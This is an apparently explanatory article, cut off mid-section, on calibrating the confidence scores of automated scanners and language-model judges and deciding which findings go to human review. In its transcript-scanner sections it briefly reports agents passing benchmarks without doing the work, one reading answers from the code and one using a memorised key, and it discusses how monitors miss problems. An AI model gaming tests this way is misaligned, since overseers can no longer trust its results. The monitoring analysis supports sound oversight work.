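# Calibrating the confidence of automated findings and deciding which go to human review

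## What is a confidence score, and when is it calibrated?

Confidence calibration means comparing the confidence a forecaster or machine reports with how often it is right. Much of the mathematics comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days should see rain on about seventy of them. The same reasoning applies to software that makes more judgements than people can check. Automated systems now grade chatbot answers, read the logs of other AI systems, flag posts for moderators, pick out suspicious payments and report flaws in code. Many attach a confidence score to each judgement, and the organisations that run them use the score to decide what a person needs to look at.

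A finding is one claim that an automated system makes about one item, such as "this code has a flaw" or "this answer is wrong". Its confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the claim is correct. The operator can then report the finding (publish it or act on it unchecked), escalate it to a human reviewer, or drop it. Operators commonly set two cut-offs, then report findings that score above the upper one, drop those below the lower one, and escalate the rest.

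### A scanner that reads transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It produces a transcript of everything it did. These transcripts are long, and people cannot read them all. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scanner" for any automated method of detecting patterns in them, from a keyword search to a second language model with a written rubric. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, for calls to tools that do not exist, and for signs that a model knows it is being tested.

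*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes scanners built to find tests that agents can pass without doing the work. One task told an agent to run three scripts and then report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent read the labels from the plotting script's code and never ran the scripts. The scanner and a human grader both gave this transcript a 3, the top grade on a severity scale from 0 to 3, which makes the finding true. Other cases are less clear. In a hacking exercise, an agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data, and both the scanners and the human grader gave the transcript a 1, "potential evidence".

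Severity and confidence are different, though a scale like this one mixes them a little. A scanner can give high confidence to a trivial fault and low confidence to a serious one. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking the scanner for a separate confidence value, which helps to sort clear cases from unclear ones. The range of that value depends on what it refers to. If a system must choose between two labels and reports the probability of the label it chose, the value can never go below 0.5. A score for the claim itself can go lower, so a finding with confidence 0.30 is one the system raised despite scoring it as more likely false than true.

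### False reports, missed findings and the base rate

A scanner can raise a wrong finding, which becomes a false report if nobody stops it, or fail to flag a real problem, which is a missed finding. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a checker accepts, and specificity is the share of false cases that it rejects. For a scanner, these are the share of real violations it flags and the share of clean transcripts it does not flag. Both measures can also describe a human reviewer who checks the scanner's findings.

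Neither number gives the chance that a particular flag is correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the problem is really there. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $\pi$, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Mohl and colleagues' results show how much the base rate matters. They compared their scanners with human grades and weighted the sample to represent the full set of transcripts. The table gives their figures for the scanners that ran on GPT-5.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

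| Flaw sought | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Implied base rate | Implied share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible to the agent | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 13% | 39% |
| Task open to guessing | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 19% | 61% |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 7% | 38% |
| Broken tools | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 3% | 17% |

The scanner for broken tools has higher sensitivity and specificity than the scanner for visible answers. But because broken tools are rarer, only about one in six of its flags is right, compared with two in five for the visible-answer scanner. The intervals are wide (the sensitivity for broken tools could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The human graders could also see the scanners' output while they graded, which may have inflated their agreement with the scanners. Dubois and colleagues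 recommend blind grading.

When real problems are very rare, false flags can outnumber true ones even if a monitor's specificity is high. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's account of a monitor that read tens of millions of transcripts from the company's internal coding agents over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. On ten million clean transcripts, a specificity of 0.84 would produce 1.6 million false flags and even 0.999 would produce 10,000, so a monitor at that scale has to leave almost all transcripts unflagged.

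A short list of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this covers only what employees noticed. Reading a sample of what the scanner didn't flag is a more direct check. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for any scanner that outputs only its detections, and Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark.

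### A batch of 1,000 findings

Suppose that a scanner raises 1,000 findings at four levels of confidence, and that people later check every one. The verdict of such a check is the outcome label. Sorting the findings by confidence gives a reliability table:

| Confidence | Findings | True | Observed accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
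| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All | 1,000 | 665 | 0.665 | | 0.105 |

A score is calibrated if, of the findings given confidence $p$, a share $p$ turn out to be correct. Write $S$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the finding is true and 0 if it is false. Calibration then means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the system uses.}$$

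Calibration is a property of groups of findings. One false finding at 0.95 doesn't show that the score is miscalibrated, since one in twenty findings at that score should be false. But if 60 out of 400 such findings were false, chance could not explain it, because a calibrated score would produce about 20, with a standard deviation of a little over 4. An operator who reported these findings unchecked would publish three times as many errors as the scores implied.

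The perfect match in the bottom band doesn't establish that its scores are calibrated, because with only 100 findings, a true rate as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.38 could also have produced 30 correct ones.

### Expected calibration error and the choice of bands

The last column of the table adds up to the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each band $b$, let $w_b$ be its share of the findings, $c_b$ the average confidence and $a_b$ the observed accuracy:

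$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

For the batch this comes to 0.105. On average, the stated confidence is about ten percentage points away from the observed accuracy.

Real scores rarely fall on just four values, so the analyst has to choose the bands, and the choice affects the ECE. Merging bands can hide errors that point in opposite directions. If the batch were changed only so that 50 of the 100 findings at 0.30 were true, that band would be underconfident by 0.20 and the ECE would be 0.125. Merging it with the 0.60 band would give a band of 300 findings with an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.50. The merged band would show no gap, and the ECE would fall to 0.085 although the scores were no better calibrated. The usual default is 15 bands of equal width, but *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes experiments in which even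 15 were too few and the estimate was too low.

Narrower bands add noise instead. If 100 findings each have an even chance of being true and all have scores very close to 0.5, those scores are about as calibrated as they can be. In a single band of 100, chance alone still produces a gap of about 0.04 on average. Splitting the same findings into ten bands of ten raises the expected ECE to about 0.12, which is higher than the overconfident batch's ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) treats this as a trade-off between seeing the calibration curve in finer detail and having enough samples in each band.

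According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bands grows with the cube root of the number of labelled cases, and the remaining error shrinks at the same rate. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so a batch of 1,000 cases needs on the order of ten bands (the rule leaves out a constant factor). Halving the error would take about eight times as many labels.

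None of the original batch's bands is underconfident, so merging them cancels no gaps and leaves the ECE at 0.105. Even a single band for all 1,000 findings gives the same result, an average confidence of 0.77 minus an accuracy of 0.665. *V-ECE* (2026) describes a method that builds on this fact. To estimate the average absolute gap, the method only needs to learn whether each finding's score is too high or too low, because the size of the gap then follows from the outcomes. Any classification algorithm can learn the direction, and the analyst no longer has to pick bands. An ECE reported without its number of bands and sample size is still hard to compare with other results.

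### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bands at all. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A true finding at 0.95 adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the sum and a false one adds $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the 60 false findings in the top band account for more than a quarter of the batch's total. The four bands contribute 55, 75, 52 and 21, for a total of 203. Dividing by the 1,000 findings gives a Brier score of 0.203.

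That number is hard to read alone. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) has a short derivation. Let $A$ be the true accuracy at each level of confidence. The squared error first divides into the squared distance between the score and $A$, plus the variance of the outcomes around $A$. The law of total variance then rewrites that second piece as the overall variance of the outcomes minus the variance of $A$ from one level to the next. In bands, with $\bar a$ for the base rate of true findings in the whole batch:

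$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (a_b - c_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (a_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The formula is exact when all the findings in a band have the same score, as they do here.

- Reliability is the squared cousin of the ECE. Despite the name it is a penalty, and a calibrated score has a reliability of zero. In the batch it is 0.013.
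- Resolution measures how far the bands differ from each other in accuracy. It is 0.033, and it is subtracted because a score that separates good findings from bad ones deserves credit.
- Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. With 665 true findings in 1,000 it is 0.223, whatever the scanner does.

The uncertainty term is also the Brier score of a system that gives the base rate every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses it as a benchmark that a useful forecast must score below, meaning its resolution must exceed its reliability error. The batch scores 0.203, slightly below the benchmark of 0.223. Correcting every band's confidence to its observed accuracy would lower the score to 0.190. The scanner would have to get better at telling true findings from false ones to lower it further.

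Two measures that both seem to measure calibration can therefore rank systems differently. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested language models that judge which of two answers is correct. Qwen3-235B-A22B was right 77.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.118, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 was right 76.9% of the time with an ECE of 0.121. Their Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.13. At those accuracies, a system that always gave its own average accuracy as its confidence would score about 0.18. DeepSeek-R1 improved on that by roughly 0.05, and Qwen3 by less than half as much. Since their ECEs are nearly equal, the difference must lie almost entirely in resolution. Tian and colleagues object that the Brier score mixes calibration with the power to discriminate. It does, but separating the score's calibration and resolution terms solves most of that problem.

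### Ranking is a separate property

The usual measure of error ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives ties half credit, which matters when many findings share a score. The batch has 665 × 335 = 222,775 pairs of one correct and one wrong finding. The correct finding has the higher score in 133,650 pairs and the two tie in 52,975, so the AUROC is 0.72.

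AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Relabeling the bands 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30 would make the scanner calibrated but leave its AUROC at 0.72. Two hypothetical systems, run on the same 1,000 findings, are extreme examples of the difference between calibration and AUROC. The first gives every finding a confidence of 0.665. The second gives each true finding 0.30 and each false one 0.20.

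| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch as scored | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.72 |
| Batch with each band corrected | 0 | 0.190 | 0.72 |
| Always 0.665 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| True findings 0.30, false findings 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.339 | 1.00 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because it gives no reason to send one finding to a reviewer rather than another. The last system separates true findings from false ones perfectly, yet its Brier score is much worse than the constant's. An operator who treated its scores as probabilities and dropped everything below 0.5 would discard all 665 true findings. After checking a few dozen outcome labels, the operator would instead set the cut-off at 0.25, which separates true from false without error.

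Resolution measures nearly the same thing as AUROC, but it doesn't depend on whether true findings score higher or lower than false ones. If the last system gave 0.20 to the true findings and 0.30 to the false ones, its resolution would still be the highest possible and its AUROC would be 0.

The separation also appears in real judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each label but no explanation. On HaluEval, which tests whether supplied evidence supports an answer, GPT-6 had a worse Brier score than JEV on the original labels (0.213 against 0.196), but it ranked its errors just as well, with an AUROC of 0.831 against 0.827. The paper uses the multi-label Brier score, which doubles the figure when there are two labels.

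Which property an operator needs depends on the decision. Ranking is enough when a team has time to review 100 findings and wants the ones most likely to be wrong. The team reviews the 100 with the lowest confidence, which in the batch are the bottom band and contain 70 errors. It would select the same 100 after any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

A cut-off that weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors needs true probabilities. Suppose a human check takes one hour and always catches an error, while a false report takes ten hours to clean up. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above one in ten. The 400 findings in the top band have a stated confidence of 0.95, which implies an average of half an hour of clean-up each, so the operator reports them all unchecked and expects 200 hours of clean-up. In fact, 15% of them are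 wrong, and the 60 false reports take 600 hours to clean up. Checking all 400 findings would have taken 400 hours. Better ranking would not have prevented this, because the problem was that the stated confidence was too high. The operator could have avoided it by correcting the scores against outcomes or by setting the cut-off according to each band's observed accuracy, which has much the same effect.

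### Calibration within subgroups

The 0.30 band is the only calibrated one in the batch, but its score can still be wrong for particular kinds of findings. Suppose half of its 100 findings come from transcripts of coding tasks and half from web browsing. If 25 of the 50 coding findings and 5 of the 50 browsing findings are true, the accuracy is 0.50 for coding and 0.10 for browsing. Each is off by 0.20, in opposite directions, so the average is still 0.30. An operator who trusted the score and dropped the band would lose 25 real coding problems while avoiding 25 false alarms about coding.

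Calibration within groups is a stricter condition, requiring $P(Y=1 \mid S=p, G=g) = p$ for every group $g$ and every $p$. It implies overall calibration, but the reverse does not hold. Overall calibration also depends on the mix of groups, so it can fail when the mix changes. If the next 100 findings at 0.30 include 80 from coding and 20 from browsing, about 42 of them will be true, and the score will look underconfident even though the scanner has not changed.

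Such differences between groups are easy to find. Mohl and colleagues' scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a set of hacking exercises, for illicit access to the answer, probably because the exercises involve hunting for hidden information. Li and colleagues fitted a standard one-number correction to JEV's probabilities on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, which covers ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, the correction pushed the probabilities towards the extremes, suggesting that JEV had been underconfident. On HaluEval and on JudgeBench, a set of harder correctness problems, it pulled them towards the middle.

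The evidence for opposite errors is limited. The fits used small samples, and on fresh items only the HaluEval correction improved the probabilities, while the other two made them worse. The HaluEval result is also in some doubt, because a human adjudicator reviewed 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong and found that the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of them. Those labels probably account for some of JEV's apparent overconfidence on that benchmark.

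Checking more groups, like using narrower bands, leaves fewer labels in each. If a group has ten findings scored 0.30 and the score is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from one to six true findings would be unsurprising. A team that splits its labels by task, language and type of flaw will therefore see alarming gaps that are only noise. It makes sense to choose the few groups that matter beforehand and collect enough labels for those.

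## How far can the confidence of a language-model analyser be trusted?

A language model's finding doesn't come with a confidence score, so the operator has to obtain one. The four common methods are to read the probability the model gave to its verdict, ask the model how confident it is as a number, run it several times and count how often the verdicts agree, and train a small predictor on the model's internal activations. They can give very different scores for the same finding. Most tests of these methods use language-model judges, which decide which of two answers is better or whether an answer is correct.

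### The probability of the verdict

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. If a judge must answer A or B, the operator reads the logits $l_A$ and $l_B$ at the point of the verdict and converts them into a probability:

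$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max\{p(A),\, 1 - p(A)\}$$

If A's logit is higher by 3, the judge answers A with a confidence of 0.95. This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the logits anyway.

The token probability of "A" is the probability that the judge will write "A", which may be far from the probability that A is correct. Many judges now reason in writing before they answer, and a judge that has just argued for A will almost certainly write "A" next, even if the argument is bad. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such judges on JudgeBench, the set of harder correctness problems. Scores based on the highest token probability had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64. For five of the seven judges it was below 0.52, at best barely better than chance.

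Operators can't always get token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4.1.

### A number that the model states

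The operator can ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with its verdict. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output. The usual failure is that the numbers cluster near the top of the scale and barely change with accuracy.

Tian and colleagues collected stated confidence from 14 models on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of answers. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. A model's accuracy plus its ECE is an upper limit on its average confidence, and equals it when the model is overconfident in every confidence band. For 13 of the 14 models, that sum was between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. Most of the models therefore seem to have stated similar confidence regardless of how often they were right.

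Tian and colleagues' accuracy figures look low. Six are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and Li and colleagues later measured GPT-4.1 at 71.7% on the same pairs, compared with Tian and colleagues' 63.1%. Tian and colleagues may have counted unusable or inconsistent answers as errors. If so, their figures somewhat overstate the overconfidence.

Prompting can reduce calibration error. Hsiao extended a standard prompt with a warning that the model had been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google checked 2,700 claims or summaries for factual faithfulness. The additions lowered every model's calibration error, from 0.091 to 0.033 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 0.131 to 0.112 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, since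 the two-sided argument alone changed the average error by 0.002 or less.

The additions lowered balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones. But the newer models were not better calibrated with the standard prompt, where GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.080 and GPT-5.4 had 0.127.

Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities on OpenAI's recent models. The comparison covers four GPT models and measures how closely their scores follow human ratings of summaries. It doesn't compare the calibration of the two methods. For vendors that no longer return token probabilities, stated confidence may be the only single-run option anyway.

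### Agreement across repeated or varied runs

Language models can generate tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different verdicts. The operator asks the question ten times, takes the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as the confidence, so seven votes out of ten give 0.7. This takes ten times as much compute as a single run, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a confidence of 1. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ECE was 0.47 with this method, which was worse than the 0.39 for its stated confidence and close to the 0.45 for its verdict probability.

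You learn especially little from repeating an identical question when a model is nearly deterministic. Li and colleagues sent 96 repeated requests to JEV, the commercial service that returns probabilities without an explanation, and its verdict never changed, but rewording the rubric changed 4 of 48 verdicts.

For a choice between two answers, the simplest variation is to swap their order and average the probabilities. On 1,850 pairs, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905. About half of the Gemini verdicts that changed with the order had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a single run would not have shown that they were unstable. Swapping did not improve JEV's AUROC (0.863 before and 0.858 after), probably because its confidence already reflected this instability. Only 3 of its 95 changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

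Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, vary the examples in the prompt instead, a method they call Simulated Annotators. The operator takes $N$ people who have already labelled which answers they prefer, and $K$ labelled examples from each. The model judges the new pair $N$ times, each time after reading one person's examples. The confidence is the highest average probability that any verdict receives:

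$$c(x) = \max_{y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x;\, E_j)$$

Here $x$ is the pair to judge, $y$ is a possible verdict and $E_j$ is the set of examples from person $j$. Jung and colleagues use $K = N = 5$, so the method needs five runs with longer prompts and 25 labelled examples. If the five runs assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 to answer A, the confidence is their mean, 0.67, whereas the first run alone would give 0.99.

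The method was tested with GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority of the human annotators, so the score estimates agreement with people rather than correctness in any stricter sense.

| Method, GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
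| Five runs, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five runs, examples with majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Most of the gain here came from averaging over different prompts. The examples in the row with random labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, yet they account for about 85% of the drop in ECE from verdict probability to Simulated Annotators. Real preferences mattered more on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, where random labels reduced the ECE from 0.196 to 0.079 and individual annotators' labels reduced it to 0.039.

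Jung and colleagues also improved the calibration of much weaker models. Mistral-7B's ECE on AlpacaEval fell from 0.374 to 0.075, which is lower than GPT-4-turbo's, but its AUROC reached only 0.632. Its confidence was about right on average but did little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method can run on any model that returns verdict probabilities.

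### A probe on the internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple model that predicts something from these activations. Radharapu and colleagues fit a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the judge's output, usually from a middle layer, to predict whether the verdict is correct. They choose the probe's weights to minimise the Brier score on pairs whose right answer is known. Scoring a new verdict then takes only one run of the judge and a weighted sum, which uses about a tenth of the compute of asking the judge ten times.

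The training data came from PPE, a benchmark with 12,700 pairs that test correctness and 10,200 that record human preferences. The table gives the ECE for judges built on Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The first row uses PPE pairs held out of training, and the other two use benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority share of ten runs | Probe |
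|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

RewardBench is the only one of these sets where the probe did worse than both other methods. It is also the easiest set, and the judges are right on most of its pairs, so stated confidence that is always high looks calibrated. The probe's scores were too low there. For one smaller Llama judge, the probe's ECE was 0.190, compared with 0.007 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that this caution could suit medical or legal uses, where a confident mistake can have serious consequences. It would also send many correct findings to reviewers unnecessarily.

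Better calibration on JudgeBench didn't improve ranking. For Llama 70B, the probe roughly halved the ECE, but its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. The probe lowered the scores to a more realistic level but was no better at picking out the errors. Across the seven judges, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of most commercial models do not have, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

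A developer who can change the model can also train the judge to return probabilities. Perplexity's Decider is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B trained in this way. On 4,850 public benchmark judgements, Li and colleagues found that the Decider was right 89.0% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.841. Without this training, the base model reached 83.5% and 0.729 using its verdict probabilities.

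The training evidently improved the ranking, but calibration still varied with the task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) for the Decider of 0.084 on chemistry answers and 0.148 on chatbot replies about health.

### Confident errors in current judges

In the largest recent comparison, Li and colleagues tested JEV against 14 language models and two reward models, which score answers without writing a judgement. The 5,172 base judgements included 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench and 3,000 HaluEval answers to check against supplied evidence. The rest were final answers to grade and easy control items. The language models had to state a probability for every possible verdict without explanation, so the study compares JEV's own probabilities with the language models' stated confidence.

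Benchmark labels can be wrong, so a team member reviewed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The review covered all 163 items that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong in a subset of 990, plus 20 controls. The two judges disagreed on 69 JudgeBench items, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. The acknowledgements list a US government grant, a Carnegie Mellon centre and free API credits from OpenAI, but no support from TypeSafe, which sells JEV.

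JEV's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. The figures in the two middle rows follow from the totals that Li and colleagues report.

| JEV's confidence | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% |
| 0.6 to below 0.9 | 892 | about 71% |
| 0.9 to below 1 | 1,412 | about 90% |
| 1 | 2,332 | 97.8% |

A confidence of 1 should mean no errors, but findings with that confidence included about 50. Accuracy still differs enough between confidence bands to help decide which findings go to human review. Where JEV's confidence was 0.9 or above, JEV and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%), and GPT-6's advantage came entirely from findings where JEV's confidence was lower.

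Errors made at high confidence matter most, because an operator would report those findings unchecked. The next table shows the share of each judge's errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The error counts are approximate because most come from the rounded accuracy figures.

| Judge | RewardBench errors | Share at 0.9 or above | JudgeBench errors | Share at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
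| JEV | 113 | 21% | 75 | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 113 | 41% | 24 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 53% | 44 | 68% |

A low share of errors made with high confidence doesn't guarantee few confident errors. On JudgeBench, JEV made nine confident errors and GPT-6 about six, because JEV made three times as many errors overall. JEV also gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to only 138 of the 350 pairs, so 6.5% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6's. The operator needs the share to estimate what proportion of the errors a review of low-confidence findings could catch, and the error rate to judge how reliable the unreviewed findings are. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the three on RewardBench, yet more than half of its errors there would have escaped such a review.

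Confidence was a weaker guide to correctness when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in different writing styles. JEV chose correctly in 85.4% of cases when both answers had the same style and in 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The AUROC of JEV's confidence dropped from 0.839 to 0.764. When JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, 26 of 151 verdicts were wrong on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, compared with 7 of 136 on pairs with matching styles. The error rate on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer became small only at a confidence of 0.99 or above, where 5 of 354 verdicts were wrong.

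This could be a serious weakness for a scanner that reads an agent's own polished account of its work. But none of these tests used long agent transcripts, so the effect may be larger or smaller there.

The judges did worst when they had to check prose without a reference. Li and colleagues used 200 general chatbot responses, half of them labelled by humans as containing false statements. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the labels, while their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, where 0.5 is chance level. Its Brier score comes to 0.41, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

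No cut-off can make such a score useful. The same three judges agreed with about 69% of the labels on summaries when they had the source document. The two samples differ in content and in who labelled them, so the missing reference may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Why a second model may add little

If one model's confidence is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to have a second model confirm the finding. How much this helps depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Let $a$ be the share of the first model's findings that are true, $t$ the share of those true findings that the second model confirms, and $r$ the share of the false findings that it also confirms. After a confirmation, the chance that a finding is true is

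$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{confirmed}) = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,r}$$

This is higher than $a$ only if $t$ is larger than $r$.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured something close to $r$. JEV and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same texts against rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The other three judges had given the same wrong grade as JEV in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, estimated from how often each judge gave that wrong grade on comparable items. Rao and Callison-Burch declare no incentive from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

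These rates make a large difference in the batch of 1,000 findings, where the top band has 340 true findings and 60 false ones. If a second model confirms all the true findings and half of the false ones, 370 findings remain and 92% of them are true. If it confirms all the true findings and 96% of the false ones, about 398 remain and 85.5% are true, barely more than the 85% before the second check. An operator who assumed that the two models' errors were independent would think the confirmed findings much more reliable than they were.

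Neither using more expensive models nor letting the judges reason for longer solved the problem. The more expensive model from each of the same vendors repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors, and the original three judges repeated 97.2% when they reasoned for longer. The three judges repeated a somewhat smaller share of the Decider's confident errors, 86.5%, compared with the 47.9% expected if the models erred independently.

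Of these errors, 72 came from datasets with several human raters. In 62 of those, the raters had disagreed about the item, so the grade the judges agreed on may sometimes have been defensible. That can't explain the other 10, where the raters were unanimous.

Other evidence suggests that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger between models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing a second model from a different vendor should therefore help a little, but two strong models may still give the same wrong answer.

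A second model can help when the first is weak at the task and reports low confidence. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, most of which JEV had made at low confidence. Across all three public benchmarks, JEV reported a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items, and the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of them. GPT-6 could therefore have corrected at most 2 of JEV's roughly 50 errors on these items, and some of those 50 are probably mistakes in the benchmark labels. To find confident errors, an operator needs a check that is likely to fail on different findings than the models do, such as running the code that a finding describes as broken or having a person read a random sample of the confident findings.

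## How are scores corrected when only some findings are ever checked?

To correct a confidence score, an operator compares it with outcome labels and replaces it with a value closer to the observed accuracy. This is easy for the batch of 1,000 findings because people checked all of them. Most operators check only the findings they escalate, so they have no labels for the ones they report or drop, where a wrong score does the most harm.

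### Correction when every outcome is known

The simplest method, band averaging (also called histogram binning), sorts labelled findings into bands by score and gives each new finding the observed accuracy of its band. In the batch, 0.95 becomes 0.85, 0.80 becomes 0.65, 0.60 becomes 0.50, and 0.30 stays the same. Each band needs its own labels. The standard error of a band's accuracy can be as large as 0.05 with 100 labels and 0.10 with 25. Wider bands need fewer labels in total but give the same score to findings that may differ a lot.

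Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to all the labels at once. It works on the logit of the score $s$, which is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and needs only two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them all up or down. The operator chooses the pair that minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows very quickly when a confident score turns out wrong:

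$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln g(s_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-g(s_i))\big]$$

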